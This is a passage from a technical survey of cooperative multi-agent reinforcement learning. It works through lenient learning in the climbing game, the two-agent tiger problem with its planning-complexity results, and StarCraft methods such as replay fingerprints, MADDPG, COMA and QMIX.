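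A *lenient* learner ignores most low rewards at first and gradually starts to count them. In Panait and colleagues' version, each action has its own temperature T, which starts at 500 and falls by 0.5% every time the learner uses that action. A reward above the current estimate always updates it, while a lower one does so with probability 0.01 + 2.5^(−2T), which is about 1% for the first thousand uses, 17% by the 1,240th and 84% by the 1,700th.

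When the rewards in every cell are random, lenient players at first overvalue action 2, as optimistic players do, but later recover. Both estimate its value at about 14 and use it heavily. This lowers the action's temperature, so they start to count its zero rewards and their estimate falls towards 7. They have used action 1 less, so they are still lenient about its penalties and begin to prefer it. The penalties stop once both players choose action 1.

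The table shows how often each method found the best pair. The lenient results are from Panait and colleagues, who trained for 7,500 rounds. The others are from Matignon and colleagues, who used 1,000 rounds for plain Q-learning and 3,000 for the rest.

| Method | Fixed payoffs | One random cell | All cells random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 16% | not tested | not tested |
| Optimistic | 100% | 7% | not tested |
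| Hysteretic | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Lenient | 99% | 99.9% | 94% |

Lenient learning does best here, but only if the players ignore low rewards for the right length of time. If they stop too early, penalties from exploration drive them off action 1, and if they stop too late, they spend most of training pursuing actions that were rewarded by luck. Matignon and colleagues left the method out of their tests because they found it too difficult to tune. Wei and Luke's revised version has fewer settings, but the best value for its main lenience parameter was ten million with fixed payoffs, a thousand with one random cell and ten with all cells random. On an unfamiliar task, it isn't known which case applies. Wei and Luke also found that no existing algorithm completely solved the fully random game.

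A learner should be optimistic about its partner but realistic about luck, which is difficult because a single reward mixes the two. *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Su and Lu, 2024) describes a later method, BQL, that first averages over luck, then takes the maximum over the ways its partners might behave. It converges to the best joint policy even in random environments, provided the learner samples all the possible behaviours. The neural-network version keeps only one store of experience, which mixes different partner behaviours, so it no longer cleanly separates luck from what the partners do.

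A player that knows what its partner will do doesn't need to average over random partner actions. In a single published run, Lin and colleagues had two agents write their policies as short programs. Both final programs chose the 11-point action every time, and comments in the code gave the partner's commitment to that action as the reason. Many conventional algorithms still get stuck at safer equilibria, which is why *QSIM* (2026) uses a rearranged climbing game as a test. QMIX, a popular method for training teams centrally, also has trouble with payoffs like these.

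### Nine hundred agents with one policy

Exploration can also do lasting damage when many agents learn through the same network. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) put 900 agents on a grid, where each repeatedly played the Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. Two cooperators each got 1, and two defectors each got 0. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector got 1 + D and the cooperator got −D, with D between 0.1 and 0.4. Each agent received its own average payoff, unlike in the climbing game, where all agents receive the same payoff.

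The agents shared a policy. One neural network estimated the values of cooperating and defecting for all of them, and it learned from a common *replay buffer*, a store of past experience. Its only input was the last actions of the agent and its neighbours. Training lasted 95,000 steps, during which the temperature fell linearly. Weng and Lee then switched off learning, measured the share of cooperative actions over 5,000 steps, and averaged the results over 30 random seeds.

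Agents that explored more in training cooperated less afterwards. At D = 0.25, cooperation stayed fairly high when the average temperature in the first half of training was 0.2 or less, and declined steadily at higher temperatures. The largest D at which agents cooperated 55% of the time also fell as exploration rose. The value estimates stayed bounded, but the gap between the values of cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero, so the network had converged to a poor solution instead of collapsing numerically. Weng and Lee report the same decline when agents always take the action with the highest estimated value. However, they give the temperature for that test as 1, which under their formula would make choices more random than the 0.1 they used elsewhere.

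They suspected that the network could not tell early training from late. Four cooperating neighbours might reflect stable cooperation at one stage and passing noise at another, but the input is identical. To test this, they added information to the input:

- With the current temperature added, cooperation improved a little at low and medium exploration but fell below the original level at high exploration.
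- With training progress added, it improved a lot, but only in a narrow middle range.
- With both added, it held steady and even rose slightly as exploration increased.

This is good evidence that missing information contributed to the decline. Why the network needed both signals is less clear, since the temperature fell linearly and either signal nearly determines the other within a run.

Weng and Lee also split the agents into ten random groups, each with its own network. The collapse point then partly recovered at high exploration, but this is weak evidence for splitting the network. The grouped agents cooperated much less to begin with, so Weng and Lee had to define collapse as falling below 15% cooperation instead of 55%.

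### Early accidents

When a game has several stable outcomes, chance events early in training can decide which one the players reach, and the players then stay there as exploration fades. In Claus and Boutilier's warm-up game, the players ended at each of the two equilibria in about half the trials, which did no harm because both gave a reward of 10.

It matters more in Claus and Boutilier's *penalty game*. Two players each earn 10 if both choose action 1 or both choose action 3, and 2 if both choose action 2. If one chooses action 1 and the other action 3, they get a penalty k. All other pairs earn 0. Against a random partner, actions 1 and 3 average (10 + k) / 3 and action 2 averages 0.67, so action 2, the safe choice, looks better once k is below −8. Near that point, a few lucky or unlucky rounds can change which action the players favor. Claus and Boutilier found that the chance of reaching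 an outcome worth 10 depended on the size of the penalty.

Small changes to the exploration schedule can have large effects too. Matignon and colleagues ran plain Q-learning on the penalty game with k = −100, starting at a temperature of 5,000 and multiplying it by a fixed factor each round. With a factor of 0.9, the players never settled on a joint action worth 10. They did so in 62% of trials with 0.99, 97% with 0.997, and only 73% with 0.998. In the last case the temperature was still about 12 when training ended, so the players may not have had enough time to settle.

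Unlucky samples can mislead the players even when the true averages favour the best outcome. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (Corrado and Hanna, 2025) gives an example with two actions, A and B. Both players get 12 if they both choose A and 2 if they both choose B. If they differ, the player who chose A gets 0 and the player who chose B gets 6. Against a random partner, A averages 6 and B averages 4, so both should learn A. But suppose one player chooses A, B, A, B in the first four rounds and the other chooses B, A, B, A. Each has received 0 for every A and 6 for every B, so both move towards B. Players choosing at random will choose different actions in all four rounds about one time in 16.

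Larger batches of experience make such accidents rarer. Balancing each player's own choices doesn't help, because in the example each player tried both actions twice and only the pairings were unrepresentative. Corrado and Hanna instead used a central program during training to choose pairs more often if they had come up too rarely. Over 100 seeds, their method raised success rates by 10 to 19 percentage points in three larger games. It was also the only one of three sampling methods to find the best pair consistently in a climbing game with rescaled payoffs, where the averages favoured that pair from the start. With the original payoffs, better sampling would only confirm that action 1 looks bad.

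## The two-agent tiger problem: what partial observation adds

The climbing game has no hidden state, so a player is uncertain only about its partner and the payoffs. The two-agent tiger problem adds a hidden state and gives each agent its own unreliable evidence about it. Nair, Tambe and colleagues introduced the problem in their 2003 paper *Taming Decentralized POMDPs*, adapting it from a one-agent puzzle that Kaelbling and colleagues had used. Researchers still test algorithms on it.

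Two agents stand in a corridor facing two doors. A tiger waits behind one door and treasure lies behind the other, with even odds. On each turn, each agent opens the left door, opens the right door or listens. The agents cannot talk or see each other. If both listen, each privately hears the tiger on the left or the right, and each hears correctly 85% of the time, independently of the other. If either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door and both agents hear a random sound. An agent that was listening therefore cannot tell from the sound that its partner opened a door. The agents share every reward:

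| What the agents do | Reward |
|---|---|
| Both open the treasure door | +20 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | +9 |
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

### From sounds to a belief

A lone agent starts with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left. Hearing it on the left multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, which raises the belief to 0.85. After two such sounds the belief is

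0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.7225 / 0.745 ≈ 0.97

A sound from the right divides the odds by the same 5.7, so the odds depend only on how many more sounds came from the left than from the right.

In the usual one-agent version, the reward is 10 for finding the treasure, −100 for finding the tiger and −1 for listening. Opening the right-hand door then yields −6.5 on average if the agent's belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.85, and +6.7 if it is 0.97. The agent should therefore listen again after one sound and open a door after two that match. It can act on its belief alone, without remembering the sounds.

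With two agents, both hear correctly with probability 0.7225 and both hear wrongly with probability 0.0225. They hear different things with probability 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255. Suppose each listens once and then opens the door away from the sound. In about a quarter of cases they open different doors and lose 100, so the average reward for opening is −12.2. If only one opens a door this way and the other keeps listening, the average is −7.5. If both listen again, the reward is −2, so the best two-turn policy is to listen twice, for a total of −4.

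A third turn makes opening a door worthwhile. Under the best joint policy, both agents listen twice, then each opens a door if the two sounds it heard matched and listens again if they didn't. This policy earns an average total reward of 5.2 over the three turns.

### The partner's private history

Suppose agent 1 has heard the tiger on the left twice and is 97% sure it is there. If agent 2 always listens, agent 1 should open the right-hand door, which gives an expected reward of 5.7, compared with −2 for listening. But if agent 2 is about to open the left-hand door, agent 1's expected reward is −100 for opening the right-hand door, about −98 for listening, and about −48 for opening the left-hand door too. Agent 1's best move is now to open the door that almost certainly hides the tiger, even though its belief about where the tiger is has not changed.

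Agent 1 therefore has to predict agent 2's action, which depends on agent 2's policy and on what agent 2 has heard. If both follow the three-turn policy above, there is a 70% chance that agent 2 also heard left twice, a 25.5% chance that it heard one sound from each side, and a 4% chance that it heard right twice. Averaging over these cases gives an expected value of 11.1 for opening the right-hand door and 3.7 for listening.

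Nair and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm that finds the best policy for one agent while holding the other's fixed, then switches agents, and stops when neither can improve. With agent 2's policy fixed, agent 1 faces an ordinary POMDP, but the hidden state now includes both the tiger's position and everything agent 2 has heard. After ten turns of listening, agent 1 must assign probabilities to 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 such combinations, whereas a lone agent needs only one number, the probability that the tiger is behind the left door.

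Each swap either raises the shared reward or leaves it unchanged, so the search ends at a Nash equilibrium. That equilibrium may be poor, as in the climbing game. In one variant, Nair and colleagues removed the penalty for opening the right-hand door together when the tiger was behind it. Two agents that always open that door then average 10 a turn, or 20 over two turns. Some runs stopped instead at −4, the total for listening twice. Neither agent can improve on that alone, because opening a door on a guess while the partner listens averages −46. Restarting the search from other random policies found the solution that averages 20.

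### When the partner changes its policy

Nair and colleagues could hold a policy fixed because one program planned for both agents. When the agents learn at the same time, agent 2's policy keeps changing, which changes what agent 1's observations mean.

Suppose agent 1 has listened twice and heard "left, left". If agent 2 also listened both times, the tiger is on the left with probability 0.97. If agent 2 opened a door on the second turn, the tiger has moved since the first sound and the second sound was random, so the probability is 0.5. After "left, left, right", the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85 if agent 2 listened throughout, but on the right with probability 0.85 if agent 2 opened a door on turn two, because then only the last sound counts.

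A little exploration by agent 2 can change agent 1's best action. If agent 2 opens a random door on the second turn 20% of the time, agent 1's belief that the tiger is on the left after hearing "left, left" falls from 0.97 to 0.90. At 50%, it falls to 0.78. If agent 2 listens on the third turn, opening the right-hand door is better for agent 1 than listening only if this belief is above 0.9. Agent 1 should therefore listen again after two matching sounds if agent 2 opens a door on the second turn more than about 21% of the time.

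In the corridor example, a change in robot 2's policy altered the value of robot 1's actions. In the tiger problem, a change in agent 2's policy has the same effect on agent 1 and also makes agent 1 misread its evidence. To detect the change from the sounds, agent 1 has to collect statistics over many episodes. Two successive sounds match 74.5% of the time if agent 2 always listens and 69.6% if it opens early in a fifth of episodes. Agent 1 would need roughly 320 episodes for that difference to reach two standard errors, and agent 2's policy may have changed again by then.

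The shared reward is a much better clue, since it is +9 or −101 instead of −2 when agent 2 opens a door alone. Agents usually receive this reward during training, but they may not receive it afterwards.

### What memory can and cannot repair

A *memoryless* policy chooses an action from only the latest observation. After two turns of listening, memoryless agents know only the second sound, so their best choice on turn three is to listen again. Their total is −6, while agents that remember both sounds total 5.2. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) note in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* that memoryless policies can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy, and that even finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard.

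The simplest remedy is a window containing the last few observations and actions. A *recurrent* policy instead uses a neural network that carries a list of numbers h from one turn to the next:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

where aₜ₋₁ is the agent's last action and oₜ its newest observation. The network chooses its action from hₜ. Training adjusts f, so the network can learn what is worth keeping. For the one-agent tiger problem, a running count of left sounds minus right sounds would be enough.

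Memory lets an agent combine evidence that arrived at different times. It can also make up for some missing communication, because two agents that listen for long enough both become nearly certain where the tiger is, and so nearly certain of each other's conclusions. Each turn they spend listening reduces their shared reward by 2.

An agent cannot remember a sound that only its partner heard, or a move by the tiger that left no trace in its own observations. A recurrent network also learns to interpret its observation history based on how its training partners behaved. If those partners always listened twice, the network will treat "left, left" as strong evidence that the tiger is on the left. It will keep doing so after a partner starts opening doors early, until more training corrects it.

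Storing a good policy can also take too much memory. Golowich and colleagues proved that for some POMDPs, even approximately optimal policies have no reasonably short description, assuming that the exponential hierarchy, a series of complexity classes, does not collapse.

### How hard planning becomes

Complexity theorists have measured how much harder partial observability makes *planning* in the worst case. In planning, the computer knows all the rules and must decide whether some policy earns at least a given total reward over a fixed number of turns. A learner that starts without the rules faces the same difficulty.

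Planning for one agent takes polynomial time if the agent sees the full state. With partial observations, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. All known exact algorithms take exponential time in the worst case, although nobody has proved that they must.

Bernstein and colleagues proved that planning for a team of two or more agents is NEXP-complete. NEXP contains problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Some of these problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so team planning has none either, even if P = NP. Exact algorithms probably need doubly exponential time.

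In the tiger problem, an agent can face seven histories of sounds over three turns: one before the first turn, two before the second and four before the third. With three actions to choose from after each history, an agent has 3⁷ = 2,187 deterministic policies, so the two agents have about 4.8 million pairs of policies. The number of pairs grows to about 2 × 10¹⁴ over four turns and about 10⁶⁰ over six.

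Bernstein and colleagues' proof shows why private information makes the problem so hard. It starts from the puzzle of tiling a huge square grid so that neighbouring tiles are compatible. In their version, the environment picks two cells at random and reveals one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its own cell, and the team receives a penalty if the two tiles could not belong to one valid tiling. Neither agent knows the other's cell, so they can avoid every possible penalty only if their policies contain a valid tiling of the entire grid. The grid has exponentially many cells because a few bits are enough to name each one. A single agent that saw both cells would only have to choose two compatible tiles.

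The difficulty remains even if the agents' combined observations would reveal the full state. Bernstein and colleagues took a hard two-agent problem and added a third agent that observes the full state but has only one action and cannot communicate. The team's combined observations now identify the state, but the other two agents have no more information than before.

Planning is easier if the agents can't affect each other's states. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), the problem is NP-complete when each agent's state and observations depend only on its own actions and the agents' combined observations reveal the full state. NP-complete problems are still hard, but far easier than NEXP-complete ones.

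### Observability and decodability

These results describe the worst case, and the hardest examples tend to have observations that carry little or no information. Golowich and colleagues therefore assumed that observations are always somewhat informative. Let b and b′ be two beliefs about the state, and let O be the table giving the probability of each observation in each state. The problem is *γ-observable* if, for every such pair,

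‖Oᵀb − Oᵀb′‖₁ ≥ γ ‖b − b′‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. In words, beliefs that differ must predict observations that differ, by at least a fraction γ as much. For the tiger's sounds when both agents listen, γ is 0.7. Beliefs of 0.97 and 0.5 are 0.47 apart, and they predict a left sound with probabilities 0.83 and 0.5, which are 0.33 apart. After a door opens the sounds are random and γ is 0, so the full tiger problem does not qualify.

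Under this assumption, old evidence soon stops mattering. Golowich and colleagues compared the correct belief with one that starts from complete ignorance and sees the same later observations. The bound on the expected distance between them shrinks by a factor of 1 − γ⁴ per step, or 0.76 if γ is 0.7. A policy can therefore use a short window of recent observations and actions and still be nearly optimal. Their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best in time

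H (OA)^(C log(SH/ε) / γ⁴)

for S states, A actions, O observations, H turns and a constant C. This is *quasipolynomial*: the exponent grows, but only logarithmically. For a problem of size 1,000, n raised to the power log₂ n is about 10³⁰, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹.

*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, November 2026) showed that a weaker condition is enough. A problem is *ρ-decodable* if some rule for guessing the state from a single observation is right with probability at least ρ in every state. For the tiger's sounds, guessing that the tiger is behind the door the sound came from gives ρ = 0.85.

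The robot's camera in the corridor shows how observability and decodability differ. Two different states can produce the same image, so γ is 0. But if no image fits more than two states, picking one of the two at random is right half the time, so ρ is at least 0.5. Dobson and colleagues proved that observability implies decodability, and that finding the best ρ takes polynomial time, whereas finding the best γ is NP-hard.

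Their algorithm relies on the guess being right occasionally. With ρ = 0.1, the chance of at least one correct guess in 66 turns is 99.9%. The planner could ignore everything before the last correct guess, but the time of that guess is not observed, so the planner keeps a probability for each possible time. This summary is small enough to plan with. The running time is again quasipolynomial for any fixed ρ, but 1/ρ appears in the exponent, so the guarantee is useless when ρ is as small as 0.001, its value with a thousand states and uninformative observations.

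### A lower bound that lost its support

Golowich and colleagues also argued that, if the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* holds, no algorithm can do much better than quasipolynomial time, even with γ held constant. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula built from three-variable clauses can be true. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) on formulas with n variables, for some constant c above zero.

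In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in time 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)), apart from a polynomial factor, as Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The lower bound for observable POMDPs therefore has no support at present. Neither does a second result of Golowich and colleagues, which used the same hypothesis to argue that planning stays hard if the only requirement is that each pair of states produce different observations. Dobson and colleagues still state the first bound and extend it to decodable problems, which is valid as a conditional result even though the hypothesis it depends on is false.

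None of this produces a faster planning algorithm. Fortnow points out that the consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true. The new algorithm is also only slightly faster than exponential time, so a weaker assumption might support a slightly weaker bound, though that would need a proof.

The other results in this section still hold. The PSPACE-completeness, NEXP-completeness and NP-hardness results don't depend on the hypothesis. The quasipolynomial algorithms are also unaffected because they give upper bounds on running time rather than lower bounds.

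### What teams gain by sharing

Observability and decodability help a single planner that receives all the observations. Liu and Zhang (2023) showed in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* that a team also needs to share information. They proved that finding even an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard if the agents' combined observations are informative but the agents share no information. It is also PSPACE-hard if they share information but the observations are uninformative. Both results hold for teams with a common reward and for two-player zero-sum games.

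Neither condition is enough alone. If agents with a common reward share everything, they act as a single agent solving a POMDP, which is PSPACE-hard in general. If they share nothing, one can take any hard POMDP and add a second agent that sees the state but can't communicate it, as in Bernstein and colleagues' construction. The combined observations then reveal the full state, but the agent that has to act can't use them.

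In the tiger problem, one can calculate what sharing is worth. The table gives the best average total when the agents never share their sounds, share them one turn late, or share them at once:

| Sharing | Two turns | Three turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | 5.2 |
| One turn late | −4 | 8.8 |
| Immediate | 10.8 | 13.0 |

With immediate sharing, the agents hear two sounds per turn between them. They also always hold the same belief, so they never open different doors.

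Sharing past actions can also stop an agent's beliefs from depending on the policies the others have been using. Liu and Zhang point out that this dependence prevents the usual method of planning backwards from the last turn. If agent 1 learns agent 2's action one turn late, it knows whether the tiger has moved, so what it infers from "left, left" no longer depends on agent 2's policy.

Liu and Zhang obtained quasipolynomial algorithms for planning and learning when observations are informative and agents share suitable information. The algorithms find approximate Nash equilibria in team and zero-sum games, and approximate correlated equilibria in other games. Finding the best joint policy for a team required further assumptions. The algorithms' complexity also grows exponentially with the number of agents.

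### Convergence in partially observable potential games

Two results from 2026 concern simpler learning rules in potential games, the class that includes teams with a shared reward.

*Internal State-Based Policy Gradient Methods for Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Yang and Doan, 2026) studies agents that share some of their information and compress their histories into a limited memory. All the agents update at once, using a form of gradient learning. The paper measures the *Nash gap*, the most that any agent could gain by changing its policy alone. Averaged over T updates, this gap is at most a term proportional to 1/√T, which shrinks with more training, plus an error from compressing the shared history, which only a better memory can reduce.

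The proof assumes that every situation the agents can distinguish keeps occurring, and that each agent knows exactly how much better or worse each action is than its policy's average. Real learners must estimate these differences from noisy experience. The bound also weakens if a policy almost never chooses the best action.

In Yang and Doan's simulations of a version of the tiger problem, agents with a two-step memory earned more reward than agents that used only the current observation. But the memory included the partner's recent observations, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of remembering from the benefit of sharing observations. The agents in this version also received noisy information about which doors had opened, which makes it easier to notice a partner's early move.

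Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) removed communication altogether in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*. Each agent sees only its own actions, observations and rewards, and treats its last m observations and actions as the state. All agents hold their policies fixed for a batch of episodes, so no agent's environment changes while it collects data. Each agent then moves its policy a small step towards the actions that did best. The agents must agree on this procedure in advance.

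Jordan and Kamgarpour proved that, with high probability, at least one of the joint policies produced along the way is an approximate Nash equilibrium. The cost is quasipolynomial and does not grow exponentially with the number of agents. The proof needs several assumptions:

- Each agent's state and observations depend only on its own actions, so the agents affect each other only through rewards.
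- The rewards have a potential function at every step.
- Beliefs formed from different histories move closer together by a fixed fraction whenever the same action and observation follow. This requires states that mix quickly and observations that are noisy enough.
- Every observation has at least a small probability β in every state.
- The learners keep visiting the histories that a best response would reach.

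The guarantee does not identify which of the joint policies is the equilibrium, and the equilibrium need not be a good one. It also requires huge batches. With three actions, a three-step window, β = 0.15 and a target error of 0.1, the factors that depend on those four numbers already multiply to more than 10¹⁶ episodes per batch. Jordan and Kamgarpour's algorithm did converge in simulations of a shared radio channel and a small navigation task.

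The tiger problem falls outside the theorem. When one agent opens a door, the tiger moves for both of them, so their states are not separate. The agents' beliefs can also grow further apart after both hear the same thing. An agent that has heard the tiger on the right twice believes it is behind the left door with probability 0.03, and one that has heard it there once believes so with probability 0.15. If both then hear it on the left, these probabilities rise to 0.15 and 0.5, so the gap grows from 0.12 to 0.35.

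## StarCraft battles: stale experience and centralised training

The tiger problem is small enough for an agent to keep a table with a separate value for every sequence of sounds. In a battle in the strategy game StarCraft, an agent will almost never meet the same history twice, so researchers replace the table with a neural network that takes the agent's observations and outputs a value for each action. The network can apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones, but for the same reason, an update meant for one situation also shifts the values of others.

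*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) turned these battles into a benchmark, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC). Each learning agent controls one unit, and the game's scripted AI controls the enemy. The 14 scenarios have 2 to 27 learning agents. An agent observes units within a distance of 9 and can shoot at enemies within 6. It can't tell whether a teammate that disappears from view has died or walked away. The team shares a reward for damage, kills and victory, but the usual score is the percentage of test battles won.

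### Old experience, new partners

Deep Q-learning, the neural-network version of Q-learning, saves each step in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. Successive moments in a battle are very similar, and a network trained only on the latest ones would overfit to them. The buffer also lets the learner use each experience many times. For each sampled step, training reduces the squared error

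(r + γ max Q⁻(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²

where Q⁻ is an older copy of the network. The program updates this copy only now and then, which holds the target still for a while.

A lone learner can reuse old experience safely, but when several agents learn together, old experience also reflects how their partners used to behave. Suppose robot 1 in the corridor has a buffer full of attempts from when robot 2 entered 20% of the time. If robot 2 now enters 70% of the time, entering is worth −3.2 to robot 1, but training on the buffer keeps pulling its estimate towards the old value of 4.8. Without a buffer, the old attempts would gradually lose their influence on the estimate.

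Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed two remedies, importance weights and fingerprints. An importance weight makes an old experience count for more if the partner would be likely to act the same way today. The buffer records how probable the partner's action was at the time, and the learner multiplies the squared error by

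w = π₂(a₂ | s) now / π₂(a₂ | s) then

In the corridor, an attempt in which robot 2 entered gets a weight of 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5, and one in which it waited gets 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. Robot 1 averages −8 when robot 2 enters and 8 when it waits, so the weighted average of the old data is 0.2 × 3.5 × (−8) + 0.8 × 0.375 × 8 = −3.2, which is correct.

The correction is right on average but noisy, because it depends heavily on the few attempts with large weights. By the usual measure of effective sample size, 100 old attempts are equivalent to about 39 fresh ones. If four partners have all changed in this way, their ratios multiply and 100 old attempts are equivalent to about 2. Foerster and colleagues kept the weights between 0.01 and 2, which reduces the noise but reintroduces some of the error. In the corridor, a cap of 2 would leave the estimate at −1.1 instead of −3.2. Under partial observability,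 the weights are only approximate even without these limits, because the old policies also affected what the partners had seen before they acted.

A fingerprint is an input that tells the network when an experience was collected. In principle, value estimates would stay correct if the network also received the partners' policies as input, but those policies are themselves large networks. Foerster and colleagues reasoned that the learner only has to distinguish between the policies that produced the data in its buffer, which all come from successive stages of a single training run. They identified the stage with two numbers, the training iteration and the exploration rate. Weng and Lee later added temperature and training progress as inputs for their 900 agents for the same purpose.

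They tested both remedies in an older version of the game, using battles of three marines against three and five against five. Training lasted 2,500 battles, and the share of random actions fell from 100% to 2% over the first 1,500. Some agents used a network that received only the current observation, and others used a recurrent network.

Agents with an ordinary replay buffer did better than agents without one in every test, even though the stored data was stale. Adding the fingerprint greatly improved the agents without recurrent memory, while importance weights helped them only slightly. Late in training, most weights were about 0.02 or less, so few experiences had much influence. Combining the two methods was no better than using the fingerprint alone.

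Recurrent agents gained less: neither remedy helped them with three marines, though the fingerprint did with five. Foerster and colleagues fitted a linear model to predict the exploration rate from the recurrent network's hidden state, and it worked reasonably well even without a fingerprint. A history full of random-looking moves suggests a battle from early in training, so an agent's memory can help it tell how old an experience is. They published learning curves but no final win rates, so these gains are hard to compare with later work.

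Amato points out that replay also makes the agents' joint progress noisy when each agent samples from its own buffer, because they then learn from different moments. They can avoid this by keeping buffers of equal size and sharing a random seed, so that they all draw the same episode and time step, but this doesn't make the experience any more recent.

### Critics that see every agent

If old experience misleads a learner because it leaves out the partners, one remedy is to record what the partners did. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, built this into an algorithm called MADDPG. Each agent i has a policy μᵢ that uses only its own observation oᵢ, and a critic Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N) that uses all the agents' observations x and all their actions. Training repeats four steps:

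1. The agents act, and the buffer stores everyone's observations, actions and rewards.
2. For each sampled step, slowly updated copies of all the policies choose the next actions, which gives the target y = rᵢ + γ Qᵢ(x′, a₁′, …, a_N′).
3. The critic Qᵢ moves towards y.
4. The policy μᵢ changes its action in the direction that raises Qᵢ, following the gradient E[∇μᵢ(oᵢ) · ∂Qᵢ/∂aᵢ].

If x captures the state, a stored reward and next state stay valid no matter how much the partners' policies change, because the record includes the partners' actions. Step 2 updates the forecast of later turns. The critic must still relearn its values as the policies change, for the reason given in the background section. Each agent has its own critic, which allows the agents to have conflicting rewards.

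MADDPG needs the other agents' policies for step 2. If these aren't available, Lowe and colleagues suggest that each agent can learn a model of every other agent by observing that agent's actions. They also had each agent train several policies and choose one at random for each episode, so that its opponents could not overfit to a single style of play.

Learning from a shared reward alone gets much harder as a team grows. Suppose N agents each pick one of two actions at random, and the team scores only if all pick the first. The chance that a single attempt earns a reward to learn from is 1/2ᴺ, or about one in a thousand for ten agents. Lowe and colleagues used a similar example to show how unreliable policy gradients become in large teams.

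Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, used a central critic to attack this credit assignment problem. Their algorithm, COMA, trains one critic Q(s, a) for the team, where a is the joint action. It compares the value of what the team did with the average value of what agent i might have done instead, keeping the others' actions a₋ᵢ fixed:

Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(aᵢ′ | hᵢ) · Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, aᵢ′)), summing over agent i's actions aᵢ′

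Here hᵢ is agent i's own history. Suppose the column player in the climbing game has chosen action 2 and the row player is choosing at random. The row player's average payoff is then −7.7, so action 2, which pays 7, has an advantage of 14.7, and action 1, which pays −30, has an advantage of −22.3. Subtracting the average doesn't bias the update, because the average doesn't depend on the action the agent took. The critic takes the partners' actions as input and outputs one value for each of agent i's actions. With five agents and ten actions each, that means 10 outputs instead of 100,000.

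Accurate credit does not guarantee a good joint policy. If both players in the climbing game choose at random, the row player's expected advantages are −2.9, −2.2 and 5.1 for its three actions. Even a perfect COMA critic would therefore push the row player towards action 3, through the same relative overgeneralisation that affects independent learners. In the original StarCraft tests, COMA did better than other actor-critic methods, and its best agents were competitive with central controllers that saw the full state.

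### Combining the agents' values

Value factorisation also uses central training, but it builds the team's value out of a separate value for each agent. The simplest version, value decomposition networks (VDN), adds them up:

Q_tot = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Q_N(h_N, a_N)

After training, each agent picks the action with its own highest value, and these choices together maximise the sum. QMIX, the method Rashid and colleagues developed, allows any combination in which raising one agent's value never lowers the team's:

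∂Q_tot / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

This is the *monotonicity* condition, and it is enough to ensure that the agents' separate choices maximise Q_tot. The method works as follows:

1. Each agent's recurrent network turns its own history into a value for each action.
2. A mixing network combines the values of the chosen actions into Q_tot. Its weights are never negative, which guarantees monotonicity.
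3. Additional networks set those weights using the full state, so an agent's value can count for more in some situations than in others.
4. Training reduces the squared error (r + γ max Q_tot′ − Q_tot)² on samples from a replay buffer, where Q_tot′ is the team's value at the next step. This adjusts all the networks together.

The maximum in step 4 is easy to find because each agent can maximise its own value separately. The program discards the mixing network after training.

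Rashid and colleagues demonstrated the benefit of the extra flexibility with a two-step game. Agent 1 first chooses between two payoff tables. In the first, the team gets 7 whatever the agents do. In the second, it gets 8 if both agents choose action B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. No sum of separate values can fit the second table exactly. The best fit under random play estimates the 8 as 6.5, so VDN chose the first table and got 7. QMIX learned the correct value, chose the second table and got 8.

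But QMIX can't represent a game in which an agent's best action depends on what the others are doing at the same moment, because no single ranking of the agent's actions is right. In a version of the climbing game with only the first two actions, the players receive 11 if both choose action 1, 7 if both choose action 2, and −30 if their choices differ. If both choose at random, the best monotonic fit values the 11 outcome correctly and assigns −17.7 to the other three, so QMIX would still choose the actions with the highest reward. If both choose action 2 in 80% of rounds, the best fit values the 7 outcome correctly and assigns −25.4 to the others, including the one with a reward of 11. With all three actions, the best fit fails to rank the 11 outcome highest even under random play.

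Hidden information is another limit, because an agent that can't distinguish two states has to rank its actions the same way in both, even though the mixing network receives different inputs for them during training.

More flexible methods can be harder to train. QTRAN can represent a much larger class of payoffs than QMIX, but in practice it relies on an approximation that is difficult to optimise. Rashid and colleagues found that QTRAN barely beat independent Q-learning in relatively easy SMAC scenarios. QMIX had the highest win rate overall and led in up to eight of the 14 scenarios during training.

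### When a central critic makes training harder

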